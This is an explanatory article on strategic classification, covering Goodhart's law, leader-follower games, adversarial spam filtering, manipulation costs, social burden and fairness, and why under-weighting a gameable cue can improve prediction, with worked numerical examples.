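# Strategic classification and the robustness of predictors to manipulated inputs

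## What does it mean to manipulate a predictor?

Strategic classification is the study of prediction rules that people can react to. Lenders, universities and email providers judge cases by the information they can observe, so anyone who stands to gain from the decision has a reason to alter that information. The field combines machine learning and game theory. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys it under the name "incentive-aware" learning, though "strategic" is still the more common term.

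*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children tend to do better in school the more books their parents keep at home. An admissions office could use that pattern by counting the books in each applicant's home. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the office counts them can fill an attic with books nobody will read.

In machine learning, the number of books is a *feature*, an observable quantity that a predictor takes as input. *Cue* is another word for a feature, useful when discussing what it reveals. The *label* is the fact to predict, here whether the child will do well, which nobody knows on the day of admission. A *classifier* is a rule that guesses the label from the features. An algorithm fits that rule to *training data*, past cases whose features and label are both recorded. The office that sets the rule is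 the *decision-maker*, and the family that can influence the features is the *agent*.

Books at home and school success *correlate*, meaning they tend to occur together, so knowing one helps in guessing the other. The correlation is *spurious* if it does not come from the books causing the success. Presumably much of it arises because parents who buy books also tend to read to their children. A spurious correlation can predict very well as long as conditions don't change. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a rule and the data the rule is later applied to, and in strategic classification the rule itself causes the shift.

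Suppose that 100 children apply. Fifty come from homes with many books, and 40 of them will do well at school. Of the other fifty, 15 will do well. A rule that admits only the children with many books is right in 75 cases, 40 admissions and 35 rejections. If the other fifty families then buy many books, the rule admits everyone and is right in only 55 cases, although no child has become better or worse at school. The office could have got the same result by ignoring books and admitting everyone.

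An agent *manipulates*, or games, a predictor when it changes a feature to get a better prediction but leaves the label as it was. Gaming in Hardt and colleagues' sense breaks no rules and involves no dishonesty, but it gives the agent an advantage that the decision-maker never intended. If the agent's effort also changes the label for the better, it is *improvement*. Podimata counts switching schools to get a higher class rank as gaming and studying more as improvement. Many cases are harder to place. A test preparation course may teach some mathematics along with the tricks, and a child may start reading books that the parents put in the attic only to improve a prediction. The distinction depends on the effect on the label, which the decision-maker usually can't see at the time.

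Buying books alters an observation, but agents can often also choose what the decision-maker sees. An applicant who takes an entrance test four times and submits only the best score has falsified nothing. This is *selective disclosure*, and it needs its own analysis because the expense or difficulty of changing a feature doesn't constrain someone who changes none.

The parents in the example also have nothing against the admissions office. They want their child to get in, whatever the child's true prospects, and would be happy with an accurate rule that said yes. An attacker, by contrast, wants the predictor to fail. In the extreme case, the two sides are in a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Hardt and colleagues reject that model for admissions because, they argue, the student and the college both benefit when a good student gets into a good college.

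The difference affects what the decision-maker should expect to see. A capable child from a home without books also has a reason to buy some, and that purchase corrects a mistake the rule would otherwise have made. An attacker's changes would never correct such a mistake. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, found a similar contrast in simulated email traffic when they computed how a sender would reword messages to get them past a filter. At the lowest cost of rewording that they report, the sender added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18, but added and deleted only one or two in each legitimate message. When that cost was sixteen times as high, the changes to legitimate messages disappeared, while those to spam fell by only half. Honest senders have little reason to reword their messages because they and the filter's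 operator mostly want the same outcome.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem well before computer scientists did. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many relations between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

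In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central banking blog reposted, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. That observation was also messy, because the oil shock, a property boom and bust and a jump in inflation all came in 1973 and 1974, and Goodhart grants that some decline was to be expected from those alone. Luck may also explain why the chosen measures did worst. A bank that picks the measure with the best record is partly picking one that was lucky, and luck does not carry over to the next period even if nobody reacts to the choice.

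Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". This wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). It is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but omits his hedge, "tend to". Goodhart's sentence is also about a regularity, a relation between two quantities such as money and income, or books and school success. The popular version leaves out the quantity that the measure was supposed to track, which makes it hard to state exactly what has failed.

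Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns regularities that are statistically sound but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. It does not concern flukes in the data, which Steele calls "spurious". The books are spurious only in the causal sense, since their correlation with success is not a fluke. Goodhart's law is closely related to the Lucas critique, in which the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so past data are a poor guide to the new policy's effects.

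We can't work out from either wording which measures will fail, how badly, or why some survive decades of pressure. Part of the trouble is that the name "Goodhart's law" now covers too much. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) count at least four mechanisms behind it, only one of which is manipulation by an interested party, and suspect that writers have used the term so broadly that its meaning is ambiguous.

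Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a predictor that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a feature has weight *b*, and that raising it by *a* costs the agent ½*ca*², so that each further step costs more than the last. The agent gains *ba* and does best at *a* = *b*/*c*, which makes the prediction too high by *b*²/*c*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 4, every agent raises the feature by half a unit and the prediction is 1 too high. Doubling *b* raises the error to 4, while doubling *c* instead lowers it to 0.5.

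The problem therefore grows more than proportionally with reliance on a feature, and shrinks as the feature becomes harder to change. In this version of the model, every agent shifts the feature by the same amount. The feature loses no information, so a statistician who knows *c* can subtract the shift and predict exactly as well as before, and the agents gain nothing from their effort. Manipulation can cause "collapse" only if agents differ in how far they move the feature for the same reward, so that no single correction works for all of them.

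### Leaders and followers

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the statistician moves before the agents do, and most of the field assumes the same order. A game with this order of play is called a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader publicly commits to a move, and the follower sees it and picks the best reply. In strategic classification, the decision-maker leads by announcing a rule, and the agent follows by deciding which features to change and by how much. The decision-maker then applies the rule to the features the agent presents.

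The leader solves the game backwards. It works out how agents would respond to each rule it might announce, then compares how well the rules perform after those responses. Suppose the invented school could use a supervised exam instead of counting books. On past data, the exam classifies 70 of 100 cases correctly and counting books classifies 75 correctly, so an office that only fits a rule to past data will count books. That is a *naive rule*. A leader would compare the rules' accuracy after families react. Counting books then classifies only 55 cases correctly, as before. If coaching for the exam causes only two more errors, the exam classifies 68 correctly, and the office should announce the exam. A *committed rule* is one that the decision-maker chooses in this way and then sticks to.

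The definition requires the decision-maker to keep the chosen rule after families respond to it, even though another rule may then fit the new data better. A decision-maker who was free to switch quietly would do so, and families who expected the switch would behave differently from the start.

Brückner and Scheffer had earlier studied games in which both sides move at once. They moved on because playing the equilibrium of such a game is safe for the filter only if there is exactly one equilibrium, the spammer also plays it, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter beforehand. A spammer can learn a lot about the filter by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through. The leader-follower model has the opposite weakness, since it usually assumes that the agent is fully informed. Podimata concedes that this is far from true in practice, where people seldom know the whole rule.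 The assumption is a cautious one for the decision-maker, and it keeps the analysis manageable.

### From spam filters to school admissions

The formal work began with spam. By the early 2000s, filters that learned from examples had worked well for a while, but then spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words. Each time engineers patched the filters by hand, spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) proposed treating this as a game and building a filter that anticipates the spammer's best move.

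One experiment compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipates a spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter was naive Bayes, which scores a message by adding up the evidence from each word. It missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. A simulated spammer then added words to the spam, gaining 20 points for each message that got through and losing one for each added word, so it could add up to 20 words per message without a net loss. The ordinary filter now missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer had to replace existing words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

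Those numbers are striking, but the set-up favored the aware filter. It was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer planned against the old filter, unaware that it had been replaced. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and the padding game never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round turned up in so much spam that the next filter treated them as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped them, the words looked innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two values.

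Hardt and colleagues group the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues with the early zero-sum models. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the agents in such early work as wanting only to mislead, with no preference about their own label. The payoffs in the 2004 paper don't fit these descriptions. The spammer earns points only when spam gets through and loses points for each change. The filter's payoffs are on a separate scale, where blocking a legitimate message is by far the worst outcome. The two scales don't sum to zero, and the spammer is about as self-interested as the parents in Hardt and colleagues' example.

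Other researchers assumed a zero-sum game as a worst case, and Brückner and Scheffer tested how much that assumption hurts performance. They trained filters on old email from four collections and tested them on later email. Their best leader-follower filter significantly beat their worst-case version in 48 comparisons and lost in 9. It won 57 and lost 5 against logistic regression, a standard method that does not model the spammer. It won 16 and lost 14 against their earlier simultaneous-move model, so the order of play made little difference here. On the one collection that spanned only a short period, modeling the spammer gave no significant advantage over logistic regression, probably because the spam had hardly had time to change. A strength of the test is that the later spam was real, but its senders were reacting to the filters they faced at the time, not to the ones in the experiment.

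Hardt and colleagues then extended the leader-follower game from spammers to people with ordinary goals. They call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may change the input, at a cost, before Jury applies the classifier. Their main results show that whether a computer can find a nearly optimal rule for Jury depends on the form of the cost function. Their experiment, however, was on spam, using reviews from a Brazilian social network.

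Most later work starts from this 2015 model and relaxes part of it. Podimata sorts that work into three strands. Researchers studying robustness treat every change as gaming and try to keep predictions accurate. Those studying fairness examine who bears the burden when some people can adapt more easily than others. Those studying improvement and causality drop the premise that the label stays fixed, and look for rules under which the easiest way to get a better prediction is to become a better candidate. A recent proposal, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), adds the risk of an audit to the agent's calculation.

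## How should a classifier be set when agents can pay to change their features?

In the leader-follower game of Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker publishes a rule that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. An agent can then change its features from *x* to *y* at a manipulation cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The decision-maker's payoff is the share of agents it classifies correctly, judged by their original features. The agent's payoff is the +1 or −1 it receives minus its manipulation cost.

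Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worth 2 to an agent. If the rule already accepts an agent, its best response is to stay put. Otherwise, it moves to the least costly features that the rule would accept, provided the move costs less than 2. If the move costs exactly 2, the agent gains nothing by moving, and Hardt and colleagues assume that it stays put.

In a simplified version of the admissions example, applicants with more than 50 books at home are qualified and the rest are not. A book costs 0.1 and admission is worth 2, so nobody will buy more than 20 books. There are 100 applicants, one for each number of books from 1 to 100. A naive rule admits everyone with at least 51. Applicants who own 32 to 50 books then buy enough to reach 51, and the office admits 19 unqualified people.

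If the office asks for 70 books instead, an applicant with 51 buys 19 more for 1.9 and gets in. An applicant with 50 would have to pay the full 2, so they don't buy any. The office now classifies all 100 correctly, although 19 of the qualified applicants had to buy books.

### Why a single threshold is enough

The cost of buying books is what Hardt and colleagues call *separable*, meaning it has the form *c*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)). Here *c*₁ measures what the agent already has, and *c*₂ measures what it wants to show. With books, both are 0.1 times the number of books, so going from 50 to 70 costs 7 − 5 = 2. The maximum with 0 means that an agent can always show less for free, but earns nothing by doing so.

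When costs are separable, a complicated rule has no advantage over a simple one. Suppose the office admits only applicants who show exactly 70, 83 or 97 books. An applicant with 75 hides five, an applicant with 60 buys ten, and both get in with 70. Only the cheapest point the rule accepts affects who gets in. If *s* is the value of *c*₂ at that point, an agent gets in exactly when its *c*₁ is more than *s* − 2. The rule therefore admits the same people as "at least 70 books". The office loses nothing by considering only thresholds on cost, so it has just one number to choose.

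Hardt and colleagues' algorithm finds that number using the cost function and a record of past agents' original features and labels. For each recorded agent, it computes the threshold at which that agent would stop changing its features to get in, which is the agent's *c*₁ plus 2, or the nearest attainable value below that. It then tries each of these thresholds, works out who would get in after everyone has responded, and counts the mistakes. It chooses the threshold with the fewest mistakes, or rejects everyone if that makes fewer. In the example, the applicant with 50 books gives a candidate threshold of 70, which makes no mistakes.

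That procedure is surprisingly easy. Hardt and colleagues prove that it works even if the true relation between features and label is too intricate for any fast algorithm to learn. The agents' changes erase the fine detail of that relation, so the decision-maker doesn't need to learn it. But the proof guarantees only accuracy close to the best that any rule could achieve after manipulation, which can be poor. If agents can change the only informative feature at no cost, no rule does better than treating everyone alike. Their theorem also requires about 400,000 past cases to guarantee accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best with 95% confidence, although worst-case bounds like this one tend to overstate the data needed.

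Raising the threshold also works only if the feature's scale extends high enough. Suppose that the feature is an exam score out of 100, that applicants who would score at least 90 unaided are qualified, and that coaching costs 0.1 a point. To keep out someone who would score 89 unaided, the office would have to require 109 points. It can require at most 100, which everyone who would score 81 or more unaided can profitably reach.

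### When costs have no simple form

Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is *NP-hard* for general cost functions. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for a large family of other problems for which none is known. Their proof uses a population in which every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and agents are willing to make only the 1.5 moves. Accepting any point therefore also lets in every agent who can reach it for 1.5, qualified or not. The decision-maker has to pick points that many qualified agents and few unqualified ones can reach. Choosing these points well is as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of logical conditions, a classic hard problem. The result holds even if the decision-maker knows every agent's label, so more data wouldn't help.

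In the theorem, "nearly optimal" means within a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method that comes within a few percentage points of the optimum. A version of the algorithm also handles an intermediate case, in which agents have several ways to change their features, each with a separable cost, and use whichever costs least. However, its running time grows exponentially with the number of ways.

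In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) call separability "a somewhat restrictive assumption" and note that more recent work measures cost by the distance between old and new features. They also point out that books would not stay cheap if all parents bought them. If the price changed, the office's threshold would no longer be right. For example, if demand pushed the price from 0.1 to 0.2, applicants could profitably add only nine books, and a threshold of 70 would reject the qualified applicants who own 51 to 60.

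### Equal and unequal costs

The threshold of 70 works because the office knows the price of a book and everyone pays the same. The price itself hardly matters. If each book cost 0.001, an applicant could profitably add 1,999 books, but the office could still sort everyone perfectly by requiring 2,050.

The office might also receive another 100 applicants who own 1 to 100 books but pay only 0.05 for each new one. These half-price applicants can each profitably add up to 39 books. A threshold of 70 still sorts the full-price applicants perfectly, but it admits 20 unqualified half-price applicants, those who own 31 to 50. A threshold of 90 sorts the half-price applicants perfectly but rejects 20 qualified full-price applicants, those who own 51 to 70. At 80, the office admits ten unqualified applicants and rejects ten qualified ones. Any threshold from 70 to 90 produces 20 mistakes in 200 decisions,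 and no other threshold does better.

The office in this example knows both prices but has to apply one threshold to everybody. It would sort all 200 applicants correctly if it required 70 books from those who pay full price and 90 from those who pay half price. But a decision-maker often can't tell who pays which price, and even if it can, the law may forbid it to treat the groups differently.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study this situation with two groups, one of which faces higher costs for every change. They prove that a decision-maker who wants to minimize errors will wrongly admit only members of the low-cost group and wrongly reject only members of the high-cost group. They extend the result to rules that use many features, for costs that add up across features. Since the low-cost group is usually already better off, these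 errors reinforce the existing inequality.

The tie between thresholds in the books example is a special case, which Hu and colleagues derive for two equally large groups with evenly spread features and a constant cost per step. If each further step costs more than the last, as it might with exam coaching, the most accurate threshold is the strictest one in the range, and all the errors are rejections of qualified members of the high-cost group. If each step costs less than the last, the most lenient threshold is the most accurate, and all the errors are admissions of unqualified people.

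In the books example, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, manipulation does not reduce accuracy when costs are known and equal. When costs are unequal, manipulation reduces accuracy even if the decision-maker knows them exactly, and reduces it further if the decision-maker has to guess them.

### A test on spam

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 "tips", short comments about places that users had posted on the Brazilian social network Apontador. Half of the tips were spam. The researchers used 15 features, such as the number of web addresses in a tip, the number of words and the author's number of followers. They set the cost of changing each feature by judgment, and they call the values "rather arbitrary". The costs mostly represent lost business. Deleting a web address takes no effort, but a spam message without a link is worth much less to the spammer. Removing web addresses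 or phone numbers therefore cost 1 per standard deviation, as did gaining followers, while adding words or capital letters cost only 0.1.

The researchers compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that weighs the features but doesn't account for gaming. Simulated spammers then responded to each classifier. The standard classifier would have done very poorly by comparison if the algorithm had been given the spammers' exact costs, so the researchers deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong cost weights. They also added a term to the spammers' costs that grew with the square of the distance moved, which a separable cost can't represent.

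The squared term also adds a cost to swaps between features that would cost nothing under a purely linear cost function. Suppose that raising either of two features by one unit costs 1, and that lowering the other by one unit gives back 1. A spammer can then raise one by ten and lower the other by ten at no net cost. If the rule gives the raised feature even slightly more weight, enough of these swaps will get any message through. With purely linear costs, then, a rule resists manipulation only if its weights are exactly proportional to the costs.

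Hardt and colleagues report that their algorithm beat the standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate. They also built a hybrid that treats the standard classifier's score as one more feature that is costly to change. The hybrid often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming better.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) re-ran the experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* and got a worse result. An ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed it, but only about 54% of the time, barely above chance, once simulated spammers responded. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm was right about 69% of the time when the true costs were almost exactly linear, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50% as the squared term gained weight. This is hard to reconcile with the original conclusion that the method tolerates large errors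 in the costs.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's method trains the classifier to account for the agents' responses, and it can handle many costs that aren't separable. It was right about 80% of the time when the squared term had a weight of at least 0.2, so it recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to gaming. However, it had the advantage of training on the same costs that the simulated spammers faced.

The tips in these experiments are real, but the spammers' responses come from a formula, and no spammer ever saw either classifier. The results show how the classifiers perform if spammers have the costs the researchers assumed and respond optimally. They can't show whether real spammers have those costs or would find a trick that the 15 features don't capture.

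### Who pays for a stricter rule?

Even when the office gets every decision right, some qualified applicants have to pay for books they don't need. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use the term *social burden* for the average cost that a qualified agent has to pay to get accepted. For the original 100 applicants, who all pay 0.1 a book, it rises with the threshold like this:

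| Threshold | Correct decisions (of 100) | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 51 books | 81 | 0 |
| 60 books | 90 | 0.09 |
| 70 books | 100 | 0.38 |

Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy and burden conflict in this way for a broad class of costs. In their model, an agent's features determine how likely it is to be qualified. Raising that likelihood costs the agent more the larger the increase, and lowering it is free. As the decision-maker raises the threshold above the naive level, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, while the burden never decreases. Any rule that is more accurate than the naive one therefore imposes a larger burden.

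They conclude that decision-makers should often stop short of the most accurate threshold. In the books example, a threshold of 60 achieves about half of the gain in accuracy while imposing about a quarter of the burden. An aid agency faces a similar choice after a disaster. The people who most need help may find a strict test very hard to meet, but false claims use up supplies that others need.

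Milli and colleagues also see some merit in *Nash equilibria*, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own move. In such an equilibrium, the rule is the best fit to the data it produces. In the books example, every threshold from 60 to 70 is an equilibrium, so an office could settle on one that is easier on applicants than the committed rule of 70. But Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that such equilibria are fragile. If a few applicants never buy books, whatever the rule, then at a threshold of 70 the only applicants who show 51 to 69 books are the qualified ones in this group. An office that refits its rule will lower the threshold to admit them, the other applicants will respond, and the refitting will never reach a stable rule.

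The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues find that, under fairly mild conditions, the burden is larger for groups whose qualified members tend to have weaker features and for groups that pay more for the same change, and the gap between groups widens as the threshold rises. In the example with 200 applicants, a threshold of 70 imposes a burden of 0.19 on half-price applicants and 0.38 on full-price ones. Raising the threshold to 90 increases the burdens to 0.78 and 1.56, which makes the gap about four times as large, while the office makes the same number of mistakes.

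Milli and colleagues illustrated the theory with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If each extra point costs everyone the same, a lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap in burden between the groups. The data show the difference in scores, but the equal cost per point is an assumption, since the data don't record what anyone spent to raise a score.

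Common fairness tests can miss these unequal costs. For example, *equality of opportunity* requires a rule to accept the same share of qualified people in every group. A threshold of 70 books passes because it accepts every qualified applicant, yet full-price applicants pay twice as much for the same result. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes this point about equality of opportunity. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show more broadly that standard fairness constraints don't guarantee a smaller gap in manipulation costs. They propose training classifiers under a constraint that directly lowers the cost for minority groups.

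*Individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, raises a different problem. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a fixed threshold inherently violates it. Applicants with 50 and 51 books are nearly identical, but the office rejects one and admits the other. Their outcomes differ less than this suggests, though, because the admitted applicant spends 1.9 to gain 2.

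### When subsidies backfire

Hu and colleagues find that subsidizing the people who face higher costs can leave everyone except the decision-maker worse off. Suppose the office has set a threshold of 70 and then offers to pay half the price of books for full-price applicants. All 200 applicants now pay 0.05 per book, so an office that cares mainly about accuracy will raise the threshold to 90, which sorts them perfectly. A full-price applicant with 60 books used to spend 1 on ten more, but now spends 1.5 on 30 more. Every qualified applicant with fewer than 90 books pays more than before, and 20 unqualified half-price applicants lose their places. Only the office gains, provided that the subsidy costs it less than the mistakes did.

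Hu and colleagues' own example has a similar outcome. Features run from 0 to 1, and acceptance is worth 1. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker does best with a threshold of about 0.40, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. If it can offer a subsidy, it pays about 44% of that group's costs and raises the threshold to about 0.55. A disadvantaged applicant who starts at 0.35 now has to pay 0.99 to get in, up from 0.47. Some qualified members who start slightly lower no longer get in, and nobody in either group is better off.

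The proof shows that a subsidy can backfire, but not how often. The harm comes from the higher threshold the decision-maker sets after the subsidy. As Hu and colleagues point out, a decision-maker who really wants to help can avoid this harm by keeping the classifier unchanged.

### Does accuracy have to be a burden?

Milli and colleagues' theorem depends on reducing an agent's features to a single scale, the likelihood of being qualified. On that scale, rules differ only in how strict they are. When there are many features and the costs of changing them don't track that likelihood, rules can also differ in which changes they reward, so two equally accurate rules may require changes that cost agents different amounts.

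Levanon and Rosenfeld used data on credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted, to train classifiers with an added penalty for social burden. A mild penalty reduced the burden considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found something similar on real data with simulated responses. Burden tended to be highest for models of middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy could also impose very different burdens. A decision-maker can therefore reduce the burden by choosing carefully among accurate rules, possibly without losing much accuracy.

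A burden may also be easier to justify if the effort makes people better qualified. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model (*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, 2025), a firm that anticipates gaming sets stricter thresholds, which push agents toward improvement.

Jagadeesan and colleagues trace part of the burden to the assumption that agents respond perfectly. They consider a broad class of alternatives, in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the threshold falls. Within this class, the decision-maker sets the highest threshold, and so imposes the largest burden, when it assumes perfect response. If people respond less exactly, a rule designed for perfect response is less accurate and harder on qualified people than it could be. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each agent aims at a slightly wrong threshold, and the best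 rule under that model is more lenient.

Some evidence suggests that people don't respond perfectly. If borrowers did, their credit scores would pile up at the lenders' cutoff, with a gap just below it because anyone that close would raise their score to reach it. US lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates, but credit scores from 2003 show a smooth distribution with no such gap. This isn't conclusive, since lenders also look at other information and don't all use the same cutoff. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did once jump at the pass mark, because the teachers who graded them knew the mark, had full control of the scores, and were raising scores that fell just short. The jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012, although students still had good reason to want a pass.

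## Why does a cue lose information once decisions depend on it?

A decision-maker can correct for gaming if every agent shifts the feature by the same amount, but not if some can game more cheaply than others, like the applicants who paid half price for books. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how such differences affect a prediction.

Each agent in their model has two hidden traits. The *natural action* is the value the feature would take if nothing depended on it, such as the test score a student would get without special preparation. *Gaming ability* is how far the agent moves the feature for a given reward, whether through skill, money or a lack of scruples. The decision-maker wants to know the natural action, which serves as the label, but sees only

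*x* = natural action + *m* × *β* × gaming ability.

Here *β* is the rule's weight on the feature, and *m* is the feature's manipulability, which is the same for everyone. The prediction is *βx* plus a constant. Nobody games a feature with no weight, and doubling the weight doubles everyone's shift. Agents behave this way if each further change to the feature is harder than the last, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, except that here some agents find the changes easier than others do.

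Suppose a college uses a test with *m* = 1. One applicant has a natural score one point above average and average gaming ability. Another has an average natural score and gaming ability one point above average. If the college gives the test a weight of 1, both applicants score one point above average and the college can't tell them apart. At a weight of 0.5, the first applicant still scores one point above average, but the second scores only half a point above. At a weight of 2, the second applicant scores higher than the first.

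*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) calls this muddling. As the incentive to game grows, the feature reveals less about natural actions and more about gaming ability. If the two traits are independent and vary equally, gaming ability accounts for a fifth of the variance in test scores at a weight of 0.5, half at a weight of 1 and four fifths at a weight of 2. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the feature to more observers can make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if landlords begin to check credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game their scores, and lenders may learn less from them.

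*Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) describes how a borrower can raise a credit score by spreading spending over several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit in use but doesn't change the risk of default. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, suspected that credit scores no longer meant what they once did because people were trying so hard to raise them, though this was his impression rather than a measurement.

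### How much weight should the cue get?

The loss in Frankel and Kartik's model is the average squared difference between the prediction and the natural action. Suppose that the two traits are independent, that each has a variance of 1, and that *m* = 1. The constant in the rule can remove the average shift, so only differences from the average matter. Measured that way, the prediction is *β* × (natural action + *β* × gaming ability), and its error is

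*β*² × gaming ability − (1 − *β*) × natural action.

Squaring this and averaging over agents gives a loss of (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between agents, and the second is the loss from gaming. The second term grows very fast with *β* because the weight determines both how far agents move the feature and how much that movement changes the prediction.

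| Rule | Weight *β* | Loss from missed differences | Loss from gaming | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained equilibrium | 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| Committed rule | 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |

The naive weight is 1 because scores equal natural actions before anyone games them. In this example the naive rule does no better than ignoring the test, but that depends on *m*. Its loss would be 0.25 at *m* = 0.5 and 4 at *m* = 2.

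A *retrained equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium, so its rule is the best fit to the data that the rule produces. When applicants respond to a weight of *β*, the best-fitting weight for their scores is 1/(1 + *β*²), which equals *β* at about 0.68. The committed rule instead minimizes the total loss. Most of the improvement comes from accounting for gaming at all, which cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.318. Commitment cuts the remaining loss by 9%.

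### Why does it help to under-use the data?

At the retrained equilibrium, the college makes the best possible use of the scores it receives, so its whole loss of 0.318 comes from muddling. If it lowers the weight to 0.59, applicants game less and the scores become more informative. The best use of these new scores would give a loss of 0.258. A weight of 0.59 is too low to achieve that and adds 0.031, but the total loss of 0.289 is still lower than before.

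Frankel and Kartik prove that lowering the weight somewhat always helps in their model. Near the best fit, a small change in the weight barely worsens the fit, while the reduction in gaming is roughly proportional to the change. Lowering the weight from 0.68 by 0.01 brings a gain of about 0.006 from clearer scores and a loss of about 0.0004 from poorer use of them. Statisticians also shrink weights to avoid fitting noise in small samples, but that reason disappears with enough data, whereas gaming remains a reason however large the sample.

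The commitment is hard to keep because, once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74. Quietly switching to 0.74 would cut the college's loss from 0.289 to 0.258 for that year. If the next applicants then respond to 0.74, the loss rises to 0.370, and further refitting returns the college to the retrained equilibrium, where the loss is 0.318.

Competition makes it harder to under-use a cue. A college that under-uses test scores will lose good applicants to rivals that don't, so Frankel and Kartik expect competitive markets to end up at the retrained equilibrium. If they are right, more competition between colleges makes admissions less accurate. A dominant search engine has more freedom to under-use a cue, because websites tailor their pages to its rule in particular.

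The committed rule should put less weight on the cue than the retrained equilibrium does, but not necessarily less than the naive rule does. If sellers with worse products are more willing to buy fake reviews, gaming narrows the gap between the ratings of good and bad products, and the committed rule may need a weight above 1 to compensate. The gain from commitment can also be much larger than 9% in such cases. For some parameter values, the retrained equilibrium is barely better than ignoring the cue, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

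The advice can reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also be good at preparing for university exams. Frankel and Kartik let the target be a weighted mix of the two traits, again assumed to be independent. With *m* = 1, the committed rule gives the test more weight than the retrained equilibrium does when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the mix. A firm that profits directly from the extra effort may also want a heavier weight, while a government that cares about what people spend on gaming would want a lighter one.

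### When is nothing lost?

Gaming ability might rise with quality. Suppose that each applicant's gaming ability equals their natural score, and that *m* is still 1. At a weight of 0.618, everyone's score is 1.618 times its natural value, so a natural score of 2 becomes 3.24 and a natural score of 3 becomes 4.85. Since 0.618 × 1.618 = 1, every prediction is exactly right.

Economists say that agents *separate fully* when each level of quality leads to a different observed value, so the decision-maker can infer quality from that value. The standard condition for this, which the economist Michael Spence gave in 1973, is that agents differ in a single trait and those with more of it need less effort or money for each further step. The retrained equilibrium then has no loss, so a committed rule can't improve on it. The social burden remains, though, because applicants still spend effort or money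 on all the extra points.

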